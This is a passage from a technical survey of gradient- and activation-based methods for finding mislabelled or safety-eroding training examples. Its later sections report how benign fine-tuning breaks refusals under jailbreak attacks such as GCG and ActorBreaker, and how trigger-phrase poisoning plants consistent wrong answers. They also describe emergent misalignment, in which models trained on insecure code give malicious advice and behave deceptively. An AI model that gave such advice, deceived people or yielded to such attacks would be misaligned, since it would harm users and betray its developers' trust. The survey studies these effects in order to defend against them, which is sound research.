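Bejan and colleagues tried to avoid the decision by having an algorithm choose during training. They divided the ranking into 10 or 25 equal buckets and treated the choice of bucket as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. At each step, the algorithm picks a bucket, trains on a random batch from it, and receives a reward. The reward is either the relative fall in the loss or the cosine between the gradient of the training batch and that of a batch from a separate development set. The algorithm becomes more likely to pick buckets with better rewards, but occasionally returns to the others in case they have become useful.

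On Paracrawl, the algorithm reached 31.38 BLEU, compared with 30.45 for the best fixed cut-off. It soon stopped using the top 92% of the ranking, so it ended up with roughly the same cut-off. On Natural Questions, where filtering had hurt performance, it scored 64.33 F1, slightly above the 63.97 for ordinary training on all the data. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, F1 for the toxic class rose from 67.37 to 70.56. There, the algorithm kept relying heavily on the highest-scoring bucket, which filtering would remove first.

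Bejan and colleagues tested whether these gains came from self-influence or whether any sensible division into buckets would have worked. They repeated the experiment on the two question-answering datasets with buckets based on text length, word rarity, question type, and the overlap between question and text. None of these clearly improved on ordinary training. But they did not try buckets based on the loss, which would have been the closest competitor.

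The more common approach is to try several cut-offs and keep the one that works best on a validation set, a part of the data held back for such decisions. George and colleagues found that this depends on the validation set having clean labels. When it contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, the cut-off selected was usually one that removed nothing, and filtering brought no improvement. With clean validation labels, filtering helped most of the time. But people who have clean examples could also train on them, and George and colleagues question whether it makes sense to use them only to pick a cut-off.

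Another way to estimate the threshold is to plant known errors. One method in their survey assigns a random part of the training data to an invented extra class, so that these labels are certainly wrong, and uses the scores of these examples to estimate the threshold. This works only if the real errors resemble the planted ones, which is the same problem as with synthetic noise.

If people can check the labels by hand, the cut-off matters less, because a rare example that ends up on the list takes a minute to check and stays in the data. George and colleagues simulated this by restoring the true labels of the 10% of examples that each method trusted least. On most datasets, the resulting models did better than models trained after the same number of random corrections, even when the errors came from labelling rules.

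## Finding mislabelled examples by conflict with other examples

A truck photographed from an unusual angle and a truck labelled "frog" can both have a high self-influence. But a training step on the unusual photograph should help the model recognise other trucks a little, or at least do no harm, whereas a step on the mislabelled one trains it to predict "frog" for trucks. The mislabelled example's gradient should therefore have a negative dot product with the gradients of correctly labelled trucks.

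In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and trained a nine-layer network for 50 passes over the data. At every pass they computed one average gradient for the clean images and another for the mislabelled ones. The network memorised the wrong labels mainly between passes 10 and 30, and for most of that time the cosine between the two averages was below −0.75 in every layer. The two groups also contributed gradients of about the same total length, although there were nine times as many clean images.

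The negative cosine is partly a result of arithmetic. Once training has converged, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, so any two groups that together make up the dataset have opposite gradients. In the three-point example, the mislabelled point C then has a cosine of −1 with the sum of A and B, but A also has a cosine of −1 with the sum of B and C. Maini and colleagues found that the total gradient was much smaller than either part, so a random tenth of the images might also have had a negative cosine with the rest. The stronger evidence is that so few images nearly cancelled the gradient of all the others. A cosine between averages over thousands of images also does not show how easy it is to find a single wrong label, because much of each image's gradient is specific to that image.

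### Comparison with a trusted set

If some examples certainly have correct labels, the obvious approach is to compare everything else with them. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, do this during training, with a small clean set that need not be more than a tiny fraction of the data. For each batch, they work out how much weight every example should get:

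1. Give each example zᵢ in the batch a weight εᵢ, starting at zero, and consider a training step that uses these weights.
2. To first order, this step changes the loss on the clean examples by −η Σᵢ εᵢ g(zᵢ) · g_V, where g_V is the average gradient of a batch of clean examples.
3. Take one gradient descent step on the weights themselves, to lower the clean loss. Each weight becomes proportional to the dot product g(zᵢ) · g_V.
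4. Set negative weights to zero, scale the rest to sum to one, and use them for the real training step.

At that step, the method therefore ignores examples that conflict with the clean set and gives more weight to those that agree with it strongly. It could instead give conflicting examples a negative weight, which would train the model away from them, but *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2024) notes that this can make training unstable. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later variant that learns a single function that converts each example's loss into a weight.

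Suppose that B is the trusted example in the three-point dataset. At weights (0, 0), the dot product with B is 1.0 for A and −1.25 for C, so the method gives A all the weight. C's dot product with B would still be −1.25 if the data contained a hundred copies of C, so a wrong majority does not mislead the method at those weights. Errors concentrated in one pair of classes don't necessarily mislead it either. However, the method assumes that the clean set represents the whole task. If the clean set has no trucks photographed from the front, it offers little guidance on whether such a photograph is labelled correctly.

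A trusted set can also help correct labels. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) introduced G-BAIR, which starts from the model's mistakes on clean validation examples. For each mistake, it uses the gradient cosine to find the three training examples that pushed the model hardest towards the wrong answer. It flips the labels of the 20 training examples that come up most often, retrains, and repeats the procedure ten times. The researchers used prompt tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed before the input. This reduces each gradient to a few thousand numbers, so they could compare gradients exactly even for a model with 62 billion parameters.

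G-BAIR improved classifiers that detect offensive chat messages when 30% of their 1,000 training labels had been flipped. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.31 to 0.61 for the smallest model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for the largest. With clean labels, these models had reached 0.92 and 0.98. Using a text-embedding model instead of gradients to find similar messages helped less.

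However, only 38% to 53% of the examples that G-BAIR selected had corrupted labels. With two classes, flipping a correct label makes it wrong, so in five of the six settings the method seems to have introduced more errors than it fixed. The classifiers improved anyway, perhaps because the flips made the training data fit the validation examples, whether or not the original labels were right. The scores are also the best of ten rounds. G-BAIR may be a reasonable way to repair a classifier, but it does not reliably identify mislabelled examples.

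### Choosing which class to compare with

Averaging over a whole trusted set has a weakness when there are several classes. In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of correctly labelled film reviews. Two reviews of the same class almost always had a positive gradient dot product. For reviews of different classes, the products clustered tightly around zero, and those further from zero were as likely to be positive as negative. When the gradient is written as error times activation, the sign of the error term can vary if the labels differ, and the dot product shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident.

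A truck labelled "frog" should therefore conflict mainly with correctly labelled trucks, while cats and aeroplanes add noise to the average. The true class is unknown, so Nguyen and colleagues average the similarity separately for each class in the reference set and take the lowest of these averages:

s(z) = min over classes k of the average of g(z) · g(z′), for reference examples z′ in class k

This takes no more computation than the ordinary average. It assumes that most reference examples in the true class have correct labels, and that no correctly labelled example conflicts strongly with another class. The second assumption is doubtful where classes overlap.

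Their most relevant test for overlapping classes used news text in which annotators had labelled names as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. With some of these labels changed at random, the ordinary gradient dot product found 3,888 wrong labels in the place category and 2,584 in the miscellaneous category. The class-based version found 3,949 and 3,614. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that miscellaneous and organisation labels are harder to check because a person's name can also be the name of an organisation. The test supports the method for classes that are hard to tell apart, but only with random errors.

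Taking the minimum did not improve the gradient cosine, which ignores the length of the suspect example's gradient. Nguyen and colleagues propose normalising only the trusted gradients, but they did not test this.

They also replaced the clean reference examples with a random sample of the noisy training data. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, 34% of the top fifth of the ordinary ranking then had wrong labels, compared with 64% for the class-based ranking. In both rankings, about three quarters of the first 5% had wrong labels. One can therefore find many random errors without clean data, at least when comparing examples within classes.

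### Using the noisy data as its own reference

*Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* (Sedova, Zellinger and Roth, 2023) introduces AGRA, a method that relies entirely on comparing each example's gradient with the gradient of other examples. At each step, AGRA draws a second random batch from the noisy training data and computes its overall gradient. It then drops every example in the current batch whose gradient has a cosine similarity of zero or less with that overall gradient. An example dropped at one step can return in a later pass.

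AGRA assumes that the noise rate is low enough for the comparison gradient to mostly reflect correct labels. In the three-point example, duplicating the mislabelled point C is enough to make the method fail. At weights (0, 0), the gradients of A, B and C add up to (−0.5, −0.75), which has a positive dot product with the gradients of A and B and a negative one with that of C, so AGRA's rule correctly drops C. With a second copy of C, the sum becomes (0.5, 0), and the rule drops A and B and keeps both copies of C. AGRA cannot detect this reversal, because its only evidence about the correct labels is the agreement among most of the gradients.

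Sedova and colleagues tested AGRA on five text datasets labelled by automatic rules, such as keyword searches. The table compares a simple classifier trained on these labels, with and without AGRA, to one trained on the true labels. Scores are accuracy for YouTube and TREC and F1 for the others. The last column shows how much of the gap between the score without AGRA and the score with true labels AGRA closed.

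| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | AGRA | True labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (spam comments) | 18.8% | 87.4 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 88% |
| SMS (spam messages) | 31.9% | 71.7 | 87.7 | 95.4 | 68% |
| Yorùbá (news topics) | 42.3% | 44.6 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 18% |
| TREC (question types) | 48.2% | 58.7 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 16% |
| Hausa (news topics) | 50.6% | 39.7 | 46.2 | 78.5 | 17% |

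AGRA improved on ordinary training every time, but it closed less than a fifth of the gap on the three datasets with the most errors. These datasets also have different kinds of noise. Most of the errors in the SMS data come from the 59% of messages that matched no rule and received a random label. In the Yorùbá and Hausa data, every label came from a rule, so similar texts could receive the same wrong label. The comparison does not show whether the amount or the kind of noise hurt the results more, but real datasets labelled by rules often have both problems.

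Correctly labelled examples from a rare class can also appear to conflict with the comparison batch when nearly all of the batch comes from common classes. AGRA can counter this by sampling examples from rare classes more often. On the SMS data, this sampling raised F1 from 79.0 to 87.7, but combining it with a different loss function for the comparison lowered F1 to 49.1. The table shows the best of several such settings.

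On the YouTube comments, AGRA often kept mislabelled examples and dropped correct ones, even in runs that produced good classifiers. Sedova and colleagues argue that a wrong label can be useful early in training. For example, suppose a review saying that a film was "by no means great" is wrongly labelled as positive. A model that has not yet learned anything about sentiment can still learn from it that "great" is a positive word, but the same example would confuse a model that has begun to learn about negation. AGRA selects examples for the next training step, so its decisions are a poor guide to which labels need correcting.

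### Clusters and outliers

One can also look at how all the gradients are arranged, rather than comparing each example with a single average direction. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020), in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, expect the gradients of clean examples to form clusters and those of mislabelled examples to be scattered. Their method, CRUST, trains on the examples at the centres of the clusters.

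The argument starts from the Jacobian, a matrix whose rows each hold the derivatives of the model's output on one training example with respect to the model's parameters. In trained networks this matrix is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of its size. A parameter change along one of these directions affects the outputs for many examples together, so the model learns quickly along them and what it learns carries over to new data. Random wrong labels mostly don't follow the patterns that correct labels share, so the model has to memorise them slowly, along the many remaining directions. The gradients of mislabelled examples therefore spread out over a large space, far from one another.

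CRUST selects a fixed number of training examples, called medoids, to minimize the total distance between each example's gradient and that of its nearest medoid. It weights each medoid by the size of its cluster, the group of examples nearest to it. CRUST repeats the selection throughout training, separately for each class that the model currently predicts, and blends each medoid with a random member of its cluster to soften the effect of any wrong labels that remain. To save computation, it uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.

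Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that if the chosen subset approximates the Jacobian well and contains few enough wrong labels, a network trained on it will predict the true class of every example in it, including the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels can be at most an eighth of the smallest gap between the numbers that represent the classes. These numbers lie between −1 and 1, so the limit for ten evenly spaced classes is about 2.8%.

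In the experiments, CRUST worked with much more noise than that. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random label noise, it reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for INCV, the best competing method. By default, CRUST selects half of the data. Even counting random labels that happened to be right, only about 28% of the images would have had correct labels, so at least 44% of the selected images must have had wrong ones. The theorem cannot explain this result. A more likely explanation is that the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so "truck" is still by far the most common label among pictures of trucks.

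Errors that all go to one class are harder. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, where each class's errors go to particular other classes, CRUST reached 88.8% accuracy and INCV 86.0%. But at 40% noise, the correct label is still the most common one. If 60% of the trucks were labelled "car", the low-rank argument would suggest that the wrongly labelled trucks form the larger cluster. The best evidence for CRUST on natural errors comes from a set of 66,000 web images in 50 classes, where it reached 72.4% accuracy and INCV 65.2%. These images come from a larger collection in which the share of wrong labels ranges from 0.5% to 88% across classes, but Mirzasoleiman and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the classes with the highest share.

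*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual gradients instead of central ones. It assumes that harmful examples are a small minority in any dataset on which a model has trained successfully, so it treats finding them as outlier detection. One version uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. Two simpler versions flag the longest gradients. One of these ranks examples in the same order as self-influence at the final checkpoint, so it does not measure conflict between examples.

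Their main test used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 whose labels contain real mistakes by human annotators. They removed 5% of the images and retrained. The next table gives the resulting test accuracy, and the outlier result in each row is the best of the three versions. "Lowest probability" means removing the images whose listed labels got the lowest probability from the model, which are also the ones with the highest loss.

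| Labels | Wrong | No removal | Lowest probability | Best outlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three annotators | 9.0% | 90.87 | 91.38 | 92.21 |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 17.2% | 89.17 | 90.09 | 90.66 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three annotators | 40.2% | 82.27 | 83.65 | 84.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | not stated | 57.36 | 60.51 | 61.40 |

Outlier detection helped with natural errors, but its gain was less than one percentage point larger than the gain from using the loss. The figures in the last column are also inflated, because the best version was picked after the results were known. When 40% of labels are wrong, removing 5% of the images can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors, so this test doesn't show whether the method could clean such a dataset. The assumption that errors are a small minority also fails there. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge having no general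 way to decide how many outliers to remove.

### Wrong labels that support each other

Most of these experiments use errors that are unrelated to each other. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) compares methods on three kinds of inserted error. Random noise changes labels arbitrarily. Ambiguity noise always replaces a given label with the same wrong one, as annotators might if they confused the two classes. Concentrated noise gives a chosen wrong label to examples that lie close together, as an attacker might.

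Their own method compares activations in the network's second-to-last layer instead of gradients. For each training example, it finds the most similar examples in a small auxiliary set taken from the validation data and checks how many have the same label. If few do, the training example's label is suspect.

As Dang and colleagues moved further down each ranking, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods dropped sharply under all three kinds of noise, while that of the activation method fell only slightly. Ranking by the model's confidence worked for random and ambiguity noise but not for concentrated noise. They then removed the top 20% of each ranking and retrained. These are the results for BERT, a small language model, on a set of web search snippets in eight topics:

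| Ranking method | Random | Ambiguity | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.6 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| Gradient dot product | 86.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Gradient cosine | 73.8 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| TracIn | 85.5 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Influence function | 83.2 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Probability of the listed label | 86.1 | 87.4 | 78.0 |
| Activation neighbours (cosine) | 89.4 | 85.0 | 81.5 |

The activation method was the only one in the table that helped with all three kinds of noise. TracIn didn't help with any of them. Gradient cosine had the best result for concentrated noise but lost almost 15 points with random noise, so it would be risky to use without knowing what kind of errors the data contains. On a set of film reviews, the differences were smaller and most methods helped, though TracIn and the gradient dot product still lost about 3 points with concentrated noise.

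Concentrated errors are difficult for gradient scores, as the three copies of C were, because each error helps the model fit the others, so their gradients end up small. Errors in the training set don't affect the labels of neighbours from a separate auxiliary set, but concentrated noise hurt the activation method as well. When 5% of the snippets had wrong labels, its detection accuracy was 85% for random noise and 48% for concentrated noise. The activation method also depends on activations that suit the task. Detection was considerably worse with Llama language models not trained on the task than with the fine-tuned BERT.

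### Similar activations and conflicting labels

The good results for activations may suggest that gradients are unnecessary. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what each part of a gradient score contributes. They started from similarity between activations, which ignores labels, and added two signals separately. The training signal is the model's error on the training example, as in the error-times-activation form of the gradient. The behaviour signal is how the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a trusted example, depends on the model's output.

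The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a ranking that puts all wrong labels first and about equal to the share of wrong labels for a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise and 5,000 trusted images, activation similarity scored 0.218, hardly better than chance. Adding the training signal raised this to 0.337. The behaviour signal alone gave at most 0.224, and using both signals was no better than using the training signal alone.

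For language models, neither signal was enough by itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of which had a wrong answer after a correct explanation. Activation similarity alone scored 0.100, which is chance level, and combining the two signals raised the score to 0.984. For another 500 questions, which had a correct answer but an explanation from a different question, the combination raised the score from 0.102 to 0.509. The choice of layer also mattered. For wrong answers, middle layers scored above 0.97, but the last layer scored only 0.320.

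These results are compatible with those of Dang and colleagues, whose method also uses labels to check whether an example agrees with its neighbours. Activations indicate which examples are worth comparing, but they don't distinguish a truck labelled "frog" from any other truck. To detect the wrong label, the comparison must also include the label or the error that it produces.

The results also depend on what is measured on the trusted examples. On the CIFAR-10 task, TracIn scored 0.349 using the loss and 0.602 using the raw output for the correct class. A plausible reason is that the loss gradient of a trusted example shrinks as the model learns it, so a few poorly learned examples dominate the comparison, whereas the gradient of the raw output does not contain the error. But the same change lowered the influence function's score from 0.535 to 0.421, so it doesn't help every method.

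Removing the top 10% of the better TracIn ranking and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Doing the same with the ranking based on loss raised it by 1.1 points, and removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7. Small differences between these results mean little, because removing a random 1% of the data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 5% did, so chance variation between training runs must be considerable.

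Li and colleagues also introduced consistent errors, giving 500 science questions a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The fine-tuned model then gave the wrong answer to 81% of new questions of this type. When they scored the training data against questions that contained both the phrase and the context, with the wrong answer as the target, TracIn found most of the altered examples, with an AUPRC of 0.872. After they removed the top-ranked 10% and retrained, the rate of wrong answers fell to 5%. When the questions used for scoring lacked the phrase, no gradient score achieved an AUPRC above 0.31. Gradient comparison can find errors that are consistent with one another, but in this case only for someone who already knew what triggered the unwanted behaviour.

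## Removing training data that makes a language model less safe

Training data can make a language model less safe even when nothing in it is wrong, so checking the data for wrong answers won't reveal the problem. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they or their customers later fine-tune these models for particular purposes. After fine-tuning on ordinary questions and correct answers, a model may comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse.

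He, Xia and Henderson (2024) measured this in *What is in Your Safe Data?* using Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 520 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. The attack success rate, here the share of requests to which the model gave explicit help, was 0% before fine-tuning. In separate fine-tuning runs, one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, raised it to 35%, and one pass through Dolly, a similar set, raised it to 45%. They had already removed openly harmful entries with a keyword search, so a content filter would have found little to remove.

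Part of the explanation seems to be that instruction data consists mostly of requests followed by compliant answers. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. The activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones afterwards, but on harmful requests they had shifted towards the pattern associated with complying, and the model had become more likely to answer both kinds.

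The damage also builds up unevenly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the parameters of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The parameters moved steadily in much the same direction as those of separate copies trained on harmful answers. Most of this movement came early, while a score for the safety of the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed. Apparently the parameters can drift some distance before the model's refusals break down, so the effect of one example may depend on how far the others have already moved the model.

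### Comparing examples with unsafe answers

If some examples contribute much more than others to this drift, removing them before training could preserve the refusals. To find them, one collects a target set of harmful requests paired with unsafe answers and compares each training example's gradient with the gradients of the target set. A positive dot product means a gradient step on the training example makes the unsafe answers more likely.

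However, the same step may also make refusals more likely. An unsafe answer and a refusal to the same request share a language, a topic and a conversational form, and training on almost any well-written answer could raise the probability of both. For safety, it matters which of the two gains more. He and colleagues therefore paired each harmful request with a safe answer as well, and subtracted one similarity from the other:

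score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the unsafe and the safe answers. The loss is a negative log-probability, so to first order a step on z raises the log-ratio of the unsafe answer's probability to the safe answer's, averaged over the requests, by η times this score. Suppose example P has a dot product of 0.30 with the unsafe answers and 0.35 with the safe ones, while Q has 0.10 and −0.05. Ranking by similarity to the unsafe answers alone puts P first, although a step on P slightly favours the safe answers. Subtracting the similarity to the safe answers gives P a score of −0.05 and Q a score of 0.15, which puts Q first.

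He and colleagues also divided each gradient by its norm, because the plain dot product favoured short answers, and used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. Ten harmful requests about illegal activities were enough for the target set. To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on either the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

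| Data | Score | Highest 100 | Lowest 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Unsafe only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 13.0 |
| Alpaca | Unsafe minus safe | 66.5 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Dolly | Unsafe only | 4.9 | 47.9 | 8.2 |
| Dolly | Unsafe minus safe | 53.3 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Ranking the examples only by their similarity to unsafe answers was not useful. On Dolly, it nearly reversed the order, and the examples ranked safest did most of the damage. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers corrected this, although on Dolly even the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than randomly chosen ones, and the results varied a lot between seeds.

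The best-known result from this work is an attack success rate of 71% after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, compared with 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Those Alpaca examples were selected with a simpler score that compares activations at the end of each answer. Examples selected the same way from Dolly gave only 32%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the activation score ranked the problems in the wrong order, with attack success of 18% after training on the highest-scoring problems and 47% after training on the lowest. The gradient score ranked them correctly, with 53% and 19%. Its lowest-scoring problems were also nearly as useful for training, giving 19.2% accuracy on new problems, compared with 21.0% for the highest-scoring ones.

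Many of the selected examples involved lists or math. When the target set covered illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and when it covered hate speech, 32 were calculations or unit conversions. Rewriting the answers of 100 random examples as lists raised the attack success rate from 13% to 56%, so format explains at least part of why these examples scored highly.

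Examples chosen with Llama 2 7B also did more damage than random ones to three other models, including one from a different developer, though the advantage was smaller. For Google's Gemma 7B, the 100 examples from the gradient ranking gave 49% and random ones gave 34%.

He et al. concentrated harmful examples in a small training set but did not remove them from a large one. A hundred examples may be enough to break a model's refusals, but removing them from the full dataset might still achieve nothing, because thousands of others could do similar damage.

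### Filtering a dataset of 939,343 examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested removal at a realistic scale in *Follow the Gradient*. They used Tulu 3, a widely used public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples covering mathematics, code, conversation and safety. Storing a full gradient for each example is infeasible at this size, so they developed a compressed version called SimpleLoRIF.

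SimpleLoRIF starts from the error-times-activation products, one for each token, that make up a layer's gradient. It reduces the work in three ways:

1. Fixed random matrices shrink each error vector and each activation vector to 32 numbers before the multiplication. The sum over tokens is then a 32 × 32 table, and the computer never has to form the full gradient. Random projections of this kind preserve dot products on average.
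2. The table of 1,024 numbers is approximated by the product of two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. Only these 64 numbers are stored for each layer.
3. Only the last four of the model's transformer blocks contribute. Gradients are computed from the output backwards, so the computation can stop after four blocks.

The similarity of two examples in one layer is then (u · u′)(v · v′), and the score is the sum of these similarities over the layers. The similarity in each layer has the same form as the product of error similarity and activation similarity in the last layer of a classifier.

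SimpleLoRIF simplifies LoRIF, an earlier method that also corrects for curvature. Reddy and colleagues dropped the correction, arguing that they needed only a ranking, not an estimate of the change in loss. But a curvature correction can also change the ranking, as it did with Koh and Liang's handwritten digits, so a better reason for dropping it is that the simpler score worked.

They chose the number of blocks by testing how well similarity between training and test problems predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, the score ranked a newly solved problem above one of the other problems 68% of the time, compared with 65% for two blocks, and six or eight blocks added little. Using four blocks also cut most of the computing time. This check doesn't directly measure safety, so the main evidence for the shortcut is the retraining experiment.

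Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, as the target set. They sorted the unsafe answers into clusters and compared each Tulu example with the cluster averages. Computing the gradients for all of Tulu with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity, about 188,000, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

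They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives, with three seeds each. The first two alternatives were all of Tulu 3 and Tulu 3 without a random 20%. For the third, a language model with 8 billion parameters rated every example for unsafe content from 0 to 5, and they removed the 20% rated most unsafe. The fourth used He and colleagues' score, including its subtraction of safe answers.

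The main test was an attack called GCG, which has access to the model's parameters and searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
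| Judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| He and colleagues' top 20% removed | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate every time. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative drop for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The rate fell by 7.7 points for Llama 3.2 and by 7 for Olmo. For the larger Llama 3.1, it fell by 40% in relative terms but only 4.7 points, and random removal alone accounted for 2 of those points.

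The second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with innocent questions about related people or objects and leads towards the harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu again had the lowest rates, but they were only 3 to 7 points below those for the full dataset. For Llama 3.2, the rate fell from 42.7% to 39.7%. Most of the vulnerability to this kind of attack therefore remained.

The filtered models' greater resistance to attack doesn't seem to come from refusing more of everything. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the rate of mistaken refusals changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points, though it was already about 50% to 70%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics, code and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. Some of the apparent gains have little to do with the filter. For example, Qwen's score for following instructions rose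 from 37.2% to 46.1%, but it also rose to 45.2% after random removal of data, and the three runs on the full dataset had varied widely.

The comparison with the language-model judge is less clear than it looks in the table. Filtering by the judge's ranking removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different parts of Tulu 3, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that most examples received the same low rating, and ties at the cut-off were settled at random. In that case, the judge would have rated only about 5% of the data as worse than the rest, and nearly three quarters of the removed examples would have been chosen at random.

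Results for other cut-offs fit this explanation. They come from Llama 3.2 and the GCG attack:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Up to 10%, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. Gradients work better at 20%, where the judge probably can't tell the remaining examples apart. A judge with a finer scale might do better.

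SafeTulu also raises the question of whether subtracting safe answers is necessary. He and colleagues found it essential, but SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers and still beat their score on all four models. The two methods differ in other ways too. He and colleagues average all unsafe answers into one direction, which may blur the differences between kinds of harm, whereas SimpleLoRIF keeps separate clusters. Running SimpleLoRIF with and without the subtraction would show whether it is needed, but Reddy and colleagues do not report that test. They note that they tried only one target set and measured only general safety, not specific faults such as flattery.

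### Insecure code and harmful advice

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks with insecure solutions. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompts requested it for teaching purposes.

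Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect the code to the harmful advice. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples, and used a misaligned model's harmful answers to non-programming questions as the target set. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. The AUC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

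| Model that computes the gradients | Harmful answers from the same model family | Harmful answers from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, after insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, after insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The connection is strong in the fine-tuned Mistral model but weak in Qwen. In Qwen it reverses when Mistral's harmful answers are the target set, and secure code scores higher three times out of four. Before fine-tuning, the score doesn't separate the two kinds of code much better than chance in either model, so a developer could not have used it to screen the code in advance. It might help trace the cause after a model has gone wrong.

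Even then, a high AUC does not prove that the high-scoring examples made the model less safe. Training on insecure code reduces a model's errors on such code, and gradients depend on errors, so the two sets of code could differ in their gradients for this reason alone. Removing the high-scoring examples and retraining would test whether they are the cause, but Reddy and colleagues did not do this for the insecure code.

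### Removing bad examples and training again

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran this experiment on four datasets. Half of the examples in each were normal, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these datasets, and a language model rated the results for traits such as "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

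They first used influence functions, with the misaligned model's own answers as targets. A problem with such targets is that an answer contains much besides the trait of interest. One answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech, and the training data that scored highest for it concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the loss on the target answer with the model's activation along a direction v that represents "evil":

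effect of adding weight to z ≈ −∇(v · a(x′)) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here a(x′) is the activation for a test input x′, and H is again the Hessian. This score, called Concept Influence, measures how training on z changes the concept's activation, rather than how it changes the probability of particular words.

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait scores. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. In the reverse experiment, training on only the top 10% to 20% of the examples could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole mixture and about ten times that after training on the selected examples.

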